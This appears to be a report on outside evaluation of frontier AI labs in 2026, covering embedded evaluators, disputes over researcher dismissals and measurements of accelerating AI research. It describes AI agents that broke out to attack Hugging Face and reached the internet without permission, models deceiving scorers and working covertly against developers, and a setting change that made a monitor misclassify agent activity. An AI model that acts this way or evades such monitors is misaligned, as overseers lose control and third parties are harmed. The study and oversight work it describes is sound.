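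The researchers replied with a joint letter on 8 October and separate posts. Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that he was dismissed over how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added. Wang wrote that OpenAI had accused her of reading an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and hadn't acted on her request to remove it. Balesni said the three were dismissed because they put safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term interests. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. The Information, a news site, had published an article about concerns over OpenAI's ability to monitor Astra, and all three deny leaking those concerns to the site.

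Both accounts could be partly true. Korbak might have broken a confidentiality rule while doing the job OpenAI gave him. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't judge. An earlier dispute also went unresolved. OpenAI dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 for allegedly leaking a sensitive document. Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board* reported that he denied the document was sensitive and said the real reason was his warnings to the board.

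SB 53 would probably do little for someone in Korbak's position, because METR is neither a government authority nor part of OpenAI. The law protects formal reports of serious danger better than everyday conversations with an evaluator, yet METR's investigation depended on such conversations, since OpenAI's researchers had to explain things like how the company had assembled its datasets. If employees don't know which answers could get them fired, they will probably say less. The three researchers write that their dismissals are already making colleagues afraid to speak up, and they worry that OpenAI will use the affair to justify giving outside auditors less access. Written rules on what staff may tell an evaluator, agreed before the evaluator arrives, would protect both the company's secrets and the people answering questions.

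### How often does monitoring fail?

The Hugging Face incident proves that a frontier developer's monitoring can miss something serious, but one case says little about how often this happens. The number of incidents that become public depends on two other things:

public incidents ≈ all incidents × share the company notices × share of those that outsiders hear about

If companies notice 50% of their incidents and outsiders hear about 20% of those, 10% become public, and the three breakouts disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta would suggest about 30 in total. If companies notice 80% and outsiders hear about 75% of those, the same three would suggest five. Nobody outside the companies knows either percentage, and the companies can't know how many incidents they miss.

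The incidents that become public are also unlikely to be typical. Hugging Face had its own security staff and chose to announce the attack. The agents' unauthorised internet access in May became public only after OpenAI had started investigating the later attack. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their incidents within days of OpenAI, which may mean that companies had become more willing to look for breakouts or admit to them, rather than that breakouts had suddenly become more common.

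Two independent searches of the same records would give a better estimate. Ecologists use this method to count animals they can't see all at once:

total ≈ (found by first search × found by second search) ÷ found by both

If a company's monitors found 20 incidents in three months and an outside evaluator found 10, including 5 of the same ones, the estimated total would be about 40. They would have found 25 between them and missed about 15. The true number would be higher if some incidents were hidden so well that neither search was likely to find them. METR and Redwood Research couldn't make this estimate at OpenAI because their agreement limited them to a single incident.

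## September to December 2026: evaluators are placed inside companies

METR and Redwood Research had six days at OpenAI and permission to study one incident. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised outside evaluators much more access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made his promise in an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wanted companies to make pacing commitments, promises to limit how fast they develop more capable AI. Each company would need a way to know that its rivals were keeping theirs.

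*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei's request that every frontier developer give a team of outsiders ongoing, employee-like access. The team would check that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic would begin without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September.

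The other developers were less specific. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from 18 September, cites posts by Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft as further calls for embedded evaluators. Charnock and colleagues write in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that Musk and Nadella signalled general support, while Amodei and Altman made commitments. Google and Meta had let METR study their internal models earlier in the year, and xAI has given METR access and free use of its models for some assessments. This cooperation is useful, but it does not place evaluators inside the companies.

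### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the term Trump now wants the government to use for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft was not among them. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

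1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment. They cover hacking, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
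4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The first layer applies during training, so the Accord covers research as well as products. The board committee is also a sensible addition, since OpenAI's leaders had missed the significance of warnings their staff received before the Hugging Face attack.

The third layer is much weaker than Amodei's pledge. Under it, an outsider assesses whether the company's controls work, but the company decides how demanding those controls are. The layer doesn't require employee-like access or a public report. An audit at the lowest of Brundage and colleagues' four assurance levels might satisfy it.

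The Accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. A company that ignores it risks its reputation but not a fine, even if it is caught. Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the job as finished (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

The text says it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering binding regulation based on them. In November OpenAI still described its work with evaluators as keeping a voluntary commitment. The Illinois audit law remains the stronger obligation.

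### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic acted first. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a six-person team from METR employee-like access. The team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic also supplied equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

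METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's permission, a new right that Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, treats as central to the arrangement. Five days after the announcement, METR released a review, agreed under older terms, of part of Anthropic's August risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could have blocked publication, although it didn't remove anything.

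Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Both get less access and narrower publishing rights than METR. Anthropic is in early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI took about two months to turn Altman's pledge into agreements. In September it published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one principle gives the company time to fix problems before anyone publishes them. On 16 November, OpenAI named its first four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave. Goodfire is a company specialising in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works.

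| Arrangement | Staff and duration | What they can examine | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people; ongoing | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessment team | None | METR publishes without a veto; Anthropic can redact non-public information, and METR can say that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people; four months | Selected models and training snapshots, training data, test results, monitoring systems; approved employees | Unclear | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
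| METR at OpenAI | Team size and dates unclear | Snapshots, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a test of its monitors, agreed provisionally | None | METR publishes; OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Team size unclear; six weeks from early December | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only; their unedited reasoning; selected alignment tests; transcripts; safety case documents | None, but OpenAI covers computing and equipment | Transluce controls its report; OpenAI can ask for redactions; no results about internal-only models |
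| Goodfire at OpenAI | Team size and duration unclear | The inner workings of models, mainly to monitor and debug training runs | Unclear | Mostly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some public findings |

It is also unclear on what grounds either company could end an arrangement early. No law requires them to keep an evaluator, so a company can at least decline to renew. Apollo's and Transluce's pilots expire automatically. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

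The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most damaging term in the table. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on such a model, and if Transluce found the same tendencies in a similar one this winter, it couldn't publish that finding. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that the complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee has some power over the company and could act on the findings, but outsiders would have to trust that it had done so.

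### Seven choices in designing an assessment

Charnock and colleagues organise the subject around seven questions that a company and its evaluators have to settle before they start.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal AI agents; the agents' permissions and security controls; model alignment | All three at a minimum |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, people and documents | The same access as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers |
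| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
| When do they assess? | When the company likes; at set intervals; after certain events; unannounced | Continuously, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of them beforehand |
| What do they publish? | Nothing; a note that the review happened; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter, with narrow redactions |
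| Where do they take serious concerns? | Nowhere in particular; a senior employee; the board; a government body | A named senior employee, then the board; later, the government if all else fails |

The company should also give a reason whenever it refuses a request for information, and publish a plan for dealing with what the evaluators find.

METR's arrangement at Anthropic comes close on access and duration. Employee-like access should let the team gather all the evidence needed to check whether Anthropic tested a model before staff used it widely. Transluce's access list includes test results and transcripts but doesn't mention records of everyday use by staff, so Transluce could judge the quality of a test without being able to tell whether it was run before staff used the model widely.

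Transluce can request more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then report what it requested and what OpenAI declined, which is a useful safeguard that takes little effort. For example, a reader who learns that OpenAI withheld the usage records would know how far to trust a finding about the order of events.

The redaction terms at both companies are further from the recommendation. Charnock and colleagues recommend a narrow right to remove sensitive information. EconoTimes described Anthropic's right as covering certain sensitive findings, but according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first large report under the new arrangement, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, but METR can tell readers whether Anthropic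 removed anything and whether METR's conclusions depended on the removed material.

Evaluators have good reason to do this work on the company's premises. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single software setting could make the system misclassify an agent's activity and become much less likely to monitor it. An evaluator working on a copy of the system might never have seen the flaw, because companies change their internal software so often that a copy is soon out of date. Remote access also means sending credentials and secrets over the internet to an organisation that may have weaker security. METR reported that attackers stole one of its access keys in 2026 and later probed its public systems, though the key was only for public models and METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive.

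Companies have reasons to hesitate before letting evaluators in. An evaluator in the office can overhear things outside the scope of the work. Courts can also order a company to hand over an outsider's findings, as a federal court did with the report that security consultants wrote about a data breach at the bank Capital One. A developer that invites evaluators in may therefore create evidence for people who want to sue it, while a rival that refuses avoids this risk. Charnock and colleagues admit that this could discourage companies as long as the assessments are voluntary. That is a fairly strong argument for requiring every frontier developer to undergo one.

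One remedy they mention is an exit clause that lets a developer withdraw before the findings come out. This would reassure nervous companies but amount to a veto. A company that could leave after reading a critical draft would have less need to redact it.

### Testing four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's pilot is the most clearly defined of the four at OpenAI. An embedded evaluator could spend months wandering around a large company without reaching a conclusion. Apollo will instead examine specific claims that could turn out to be false. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reproduces OpenAI's list:

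- Training did not give models an incentive for subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- If a model reasoned about subversion, its developer could detect that reasoning.

Subversion here means covertly working against the developer's intentions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) focuses on models that try to defeat the methods used to align or control them or their successors. Apollo's first report will cover the claim about training, and its second will cover the other three claims.

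It makes sense to study the claims together because they support each other. A model might behave well in tests because it recognises them, but records of internal use can show what it did during real work. Those records are reassuring only if someone reading them would notice subversion, so the third claim depends on the fourth.

Suppose a model attempts subversion in one of every 100,000 internal tasks. Reviewers would have to examine about 300,000 randomly chosen tasks for a 95% chance of finding at least one attempt, or about 600,000 if they recognised only half of the attempts they read. If the model's written reasoning never revealed its purpose and its actions looked innocent, reviewers would miss the attempts however many tasks they examined.

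Earlier evaluators could hardly test the first claim. With access to reinforcement learning records, an evaluator can search for cases in which a model deceived the scorer and was rewarded for it. Apollo and OpenAI had already found in joint work that models can come to favour what the scorer rewards over what users ask for as this kind of training proceeds.

OpenAI will give Apollo selected models, snapshots and data for this stage. Selected material is weak evidence that something never happened. The first set of transcripts OpenAI gave METR was far from complete, so Apollo should check how complete its own records are before drawing that kind of conclusion.

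### Minimum conditions

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets five conditions for credible embedded evaluation. More than 100 people signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Staff of METR and Transluce also signed, so some signatories were describing the terms on which they would like to work.

The first condition is that evaluators must be independent. A frontier developer should not own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make payment depend on their findings. Goodfire is the doubtful case. OpenAI's researchers are the main audience for its work, which Mowshowitz compares to ordinary contracting. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but auditors don't usually have clients that may want to buy them. Goodfire's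 work may still make OpenAI's models safer, but it shouldn't count for much as outside assurance.

The second condition is that companies use several organisations with different expertise and let them air their disagreements. OpenAI does well on this condition, with four organisations. The third is transparency about methods, findings and terms, including direct communication with the company's board. It allows redactions only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and puts a time limit on the process. Neither company's terms appear to limit redactions that narrowly. But Transluce has a direct route to the board's safety committee, and will describe its working conditions using a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum.

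The fourth condition is protection from retaliation, meaning evaluators should not fear a lawsuit or loss of funding for reaching an unflattering conclusion. The last condition is access equal to that of the company's own senior risk assessors, along with candid, one-to-one conversations with staff. METR's terms at Anthropic seem close to meeting this condition. OpenAI's do not, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

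### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Mowshowitz concludes that OpenAI's programme may satisfy the White House Accord but falls short of what Altman pledged on 12 September. He is glad that OpenAI started it without being forced to, and he thinks the company chose good evaluators. But OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. Mowshowitz takes that omission as a sign of retreat.

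Limits on talking to employees drew the most criticism. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to staff, and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo may talk to. If anyone else approaches Apollo, it has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, so an engineer could not use this route to report a problem quietly.

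Even in approved conversations, Apollo can't publish what an employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

These rules give employees a better idea of what they may tell an evaluator, which Tomek Korbak's dismissal had left unclear. But Korbak called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to walk back quietly.

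OpenAI replies that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, says the company is giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

METR's agreement in August excluded any question about training, but METR can now sample snapshots from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and set its own priorities within that run. That is a big improvement for the narrow question of how training shapes a model's behaviour. It is still a poor substitute for employee-like access for checking whether the company follows its own rules, because the answer may be in a Slack thread or in the memory of someone OpenAI didn't put on the list.

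### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei's pledge cites the example of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Nuclear power inspectors work in a similar way. Both have legal powers that METR lacks.

Evaluators embedded at AI companies can report what they find, but they lack the legal powers of bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. US law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Nuclear plants must give the regulator's resident inspectors free office space and the same immediate access as regular employees. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived, and inspectors may speak to workers in private. If an inspector finds something serious, the regulator can fine the company or order it to shut down the reactor.

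A company can want some control over who sees its secrets without hiding anything, and some of OpenAI's restrictions have respectable precedents. OpenAI must approve the Transluce staff who come on site, and countries can likewise refuse individual inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly to protect industrial secrets. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Central Bank's inspectors get read-only access to a bank's systems.

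Even inspectors with strong powers and a permanent presence on site can miss serious problems. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6 billion on derivatives trades while roughly 65 federal examiners worked at the bank. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten a large cavity into the reactor's lid, although the regulator had inspectors stationed at the plant. But these cases don't show how often inspection works, because problems that inspectors catch early rarely make the news.

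The opposite worry is capture, in which inspectors come to see things as the company does. Inspectors who share an office with company staff for years make friends there, and some may hope for a job. Certain senior US bank examiners must wait a year before accepting paid work from a bank they supervised, and the US nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector stays at one plant. These rules show that regulators take capture seriously, but not how much of it long postings cause. That would be hard to measure because regulators put resident inspectors where they expect the most risk. If a bank has many examiners and many problems, its underlying risk may explain both.

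The evidence is better on who should choose and pay the inspector. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired their own pollution auditors. In an experiment by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, auditors were assigned to factories at random, were paid from a central fund, and knew that their readings might be rechecked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. Pollution is much easier to measure than the safety of AI research, so the size of the effect may not carry over. But Anthropic and OpenAI both choose their own evaluators, which is one of the practices the experiment removed.

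### METR's independence, staffing and authority

Gyges thinks that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic and that comparing METR to a bank supervisor is seriously misleading. He wrote in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, but most of his objections still apply.

Gyges objects to METR's personal ties to AI companies. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of these companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar connections would have to step aside. He also objects to METR's funding. METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, which is worth a lot of money. It also received $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving had funded. Coefficient Giving is a large grantmaker whose main funders have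 invested in Anthropic, and its former chief executive now works at Anthropic.

METR's best answer is its record of finding weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, pressing OpenAI for better data, and publishing critical findings about both. *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR takes no compensation for its risk assessments. Its funding also looks broad enough to survive the loss of one donor, since it announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. If the RAND money is part of that total, it makes up around 14%.

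A good record can't fully answer the objection, though, because outsiders don't know what METR saw and chose to leave out. A wish not to put companies off had already influenced some of its drafting at OpenAI, and friendship with the people under review could unintentionally have a similar effect. Gyges suggests that METR hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts of interest in public. That seems reasonable, and METR could do it without any company's permission.

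His second objection is that METR has too few people. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people at Anthropic would be about a sixth of METR's staff, and METR has promised work at OpenAI too. It now has money to hire, but few people are qualified. A small team can't monitor every project, but it can still do useful work by sampling, as long as it can choose what to sample.

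The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic invited METR and could presumably ask it to leave. On this point, METR once described its own work in terms close to Gyges's. In an older statement, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR wrote that it had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide "meaningful oversight or accountability".

METR has leverage because Anthropic can't veto its reports. If Anthropic removed METR after a critical report, it would have to explain why to journalists, legislators and its own staff. That prospect could restrain a company that cares about its reputation for safety, but much less so if rivals were about to overtake it and no other developer had evaluators on site. Pacing commitments would matter most in that situation. A law could require every frontier developer to host an evaluator and prevent it from dismissing one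 over an unwelcome finding. The Illinois law will only partly meet the first of these aims, because it requires a yearly audit and lets the developer choose the auditor.

### Access without settled methods

The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that an evaluator could have complete independence and full access to a company's systems and still not know how to tell whether its AI is safe. Companies don't make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled way to measure whether a more powerful model would try to escape human control, and a good score on an alignment test may only mean that training taught the model to pass it. Cotra supports outside verification but worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy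 chief, similarly told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

The best reply is that researchers need access to develop the methods. Apollo can't find out how training encourages subversion without studying real training runs, and with its four claims it is trying to make the kind of statement that Cotra says companies don't make. Evaluators can also answer some questions without new science. For example, they can use logs and interviews to establish whether a company ran a test before its staff used a model.

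But methods improve when other researchers can examine the evidence and argue about it, and the redaction terms limit what they can examine. In METR's first large assessment at Anthropic, the company removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. That may well be true, in which case publishing it could worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow down. A second evaluator with the same access could read the withheld evidence and say publicly whether it supports METR's conclusions. The AI Evaluator Forum's second condition, which asks companies to let evaluators share their disagreements, would allow this.

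## October to December 2026: outsiders begin to measure research itself

In its first large assessment at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, METR tried to measure how much faster the company was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI doing part of the work. This matters for safety because a developer whose models help build their successors might train several new models in the time it takes to test one properly.

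Until then, outsiders had to work from figures the company chose to publish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, though the company called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR used the same figure to estimate that coding agents alone had more than doubled the amount of research each person was getting done, assuming the new code was as good and as concise as the old (Kwa, 2026). Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. Even if the estimate is right, doubling what researchers get done need not double the rate of progress, because experiments also need chips.

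### METR's estimate

METR put the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff on the assessment between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic also showed METR measurements from pretraining and reinforcement learning, and its forecasts for a future model.

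They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many tests into a single score. METR found that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than its rivals do. Progress seems to have sped up, but the index is too imprecise to measure by how much.

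The estimate also depends on models the public can't use. Data from public models alone could be explained by a single jump when Claude Mythos Preview arrived, with no lasting change of pace, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). The recent internal models make that explanation hard to believe, and adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

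METR guesses that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this judgment substantially uncertain. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, by a pseudonymous commentator, offers a plausible rival explanation. OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. Nobody credited coding agents with that change, because the agents of the time weren't good enough. Anthropic may have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. METR accepts that causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It may also have seen internal evidence that rules out the rest of this explanation, but readers can't tell whether it has.

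### What readers can check after the redactions

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. The gaps were difficult to describe because some descriptions would have revealed what METR had to keep secret. The table below lists METR's main conclusions and what an outsider can do to test each one.

| METR's conclusion | What an outsider can check | What an outsider must take on trust |
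|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before | Refit the trend on the published graph; look for the same change in public models' scores | The scores of unreleased models |
| AI caused most of the acceleration | Compare the timing with other developers' trends | The internal evidence about causes |
| No bottleneck is in sight that would stop progress from accelerating further | Almost nothing | The analysis of bottlenecks, which Anthropic redacted |

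Readers have done some of this checking. In *dprkay's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph without its trend lines and then with different groups of models. Two of the unnamed internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored only 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. Anthropic's scores were rising by about 29 points a year, so this gap is a lead of about three weeks. dprkay interprets the data as showing a jump with Mythos, then a more moderate acceleration to about 1.6 times the earlier pace.

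Readers would most want to test the conclusion about bottlenecks, since it bears on how fast research could become. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to combine it. Another expert could therefore read the same files and disagree with METR in good faith. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but wants Congress to see the full version, by subpoena if necessary. That would let someone outside the company compare METR's conclusions with the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's rivals.

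### Was the early-warning threshold already crossed?

On the same day, METR published its review of Anthropic's August risk report. The report said AI was making the company's research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that Anthropic had become less confident in this judgment because its models were nearing the maximum score on its most concrete tests, which could no longer be used to distinguish a good model from a much better one.

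Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the report than in the public one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes a line from the private version: "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought that was more likely too high than too low. When METR worked through the private figures, one indicator came out at 1.97, so METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

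The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety framework has an early-warning threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they had plausibly crossed the threshold by then. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further in November and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have crossed it.

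A model can cross this threshold and still pose little risk. The threshold is based on how much AI speeds up research, while a catastrophe would need something more, such as a model able to sabotage its successors unnoticed. Crossing the threshold should lead to closer checks and stronger safeguards even if the models in use at the time are safe enough, because an early warning has to leave time to prepare.

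Whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold depends partly on what "a factor of 2" is compared with. Suppose progress is 1.9 times its old rate and AI caused 80% of the increase. Without that contribution progress would be 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18 times the old rate, so AI is speeding it up by

1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

This is well short of two, although 1.9 is close. At the top of METR's confidence interval, the same calculation gives 2.8 ÷ 1.36 ≈ 2.1. The calculation probably understates AI's effect, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI during the earlier period. The figures also describe October, when the models were better than in July. A company that wants a threshold to trigger action should define the comparison precisely. Otherwise, an honest company and an honest evaluator can reach opposite answers from the same numbers.

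METR had been harsher in May about the corresponding section of Anthropic's February report, judging that it didn't adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR thought was weak evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's argument also didn't account for the possibility that AI would greatly accelerate research before it could automate all of it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion of very low risk on that evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of later tests and because nobody had reported the model automating a key area of research.

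### OpenAI publishes its loss record

OpenAI took a different approach on 22 November and published a record of its own progress. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded that this gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood. He thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this disadvantage.

The record shows pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before later training turns it into an assistant. A test gives the model a text one token at a time, and the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. If the tokens that actually come next had probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then

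loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 100% would have a loss of zero. Perplexity, the other common measure, is e raised to the power of the loss. OpenAI has used its own private code as the test text since GPT-3.5, and keeps that code out of the training data so that models can't memorise it.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). That is equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 37% each time. Models began to solve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76, equivalent to a probability of about 47%. Small changes in loss can therefore accompany large changes in ability.

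Two days later METR published an analysis of the record, which covers 13 models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

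A long series on the same text stays useful for longer than most tests, which become too easy within a year or two. It also measures the results of research instead of how busy researchers are. But loss can fall because a company has found better methods or because it has used more chips, and an evaluator could separate the two only with access to records of the compute used for each model.

The series doesn't show that AI caused the change either. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), another LessWrong user, gw, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, solved the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of spare chips to use. This explanation fits the timing well, and if it is right, the rapid fall could end when OpenAI has caught up. OpenAI does use AI heavily for research. The UK's AI Security Institute,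 a government body that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI valued its September use of research agents at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares. That figure shows how much the agents did but not how much they improved the models.

A record of pretraining loss also wouldn't show any progress made after pretraining. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's capability index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Even at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year, a 22-point gain would take about nine months.

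Outsiders can analyse OpenAI's numbers but have to trust that OpenAI measured them correctly and left out no important models. At Anthropic, METR could examine the underlying data but couldn't publish most of what it relied on. An evaluator at OpenAI could partly check OpenAI's numbers by repeating the test on stored models, which would take far less computing power than training them did.

### Checking one rule with four kinds of evidence

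Measuring research speed does little to show whether a company follows a particular safety rule. Suppose several developers agree that none of them may start a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP until it has finished the safety review of its previous model. One of them finishes reviewing Model A on 1 September and begins training Model B on 10 September. Model B takes 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or about 70 days on 50,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

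The developer could cheat in two ways. It could start Model B on 1 August, train it for 35 days with 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, save the weights and continue training under a new name, so that one run looks like two smaller ones. Or it could declare the review finished when nobody had done it properly.

| Evidence | If the developer complies | If it splits the run | If it skips the review |
|---|---|---|---|
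| Chip records | Confirm the size and start date, and that tests ran first | Catch it if inspectors compare the weights in both runs; miss it if half the work ran on unlisted chips and the developer invents a source for the weights | Catch missing tests; miss tests whose results nobody read |
| Disclosures | Give the dates and sizes for others to check | Miss it if the developer may report each half separately | Miss it if the developer gives a false date |
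| Embedded evaluators | Confirm that the review was serious | Catch it in planning documents; miss it if they see only selected models | Catch it if they can read the review and question its authors; miss it if the review is outside their scope |
| Insiders | May confirm the dates in interviews | Catch it if someone who knows the plan speaks up; miss it if too few people know | Catch it if a tester speaks up; miss it if testers are afraid to |

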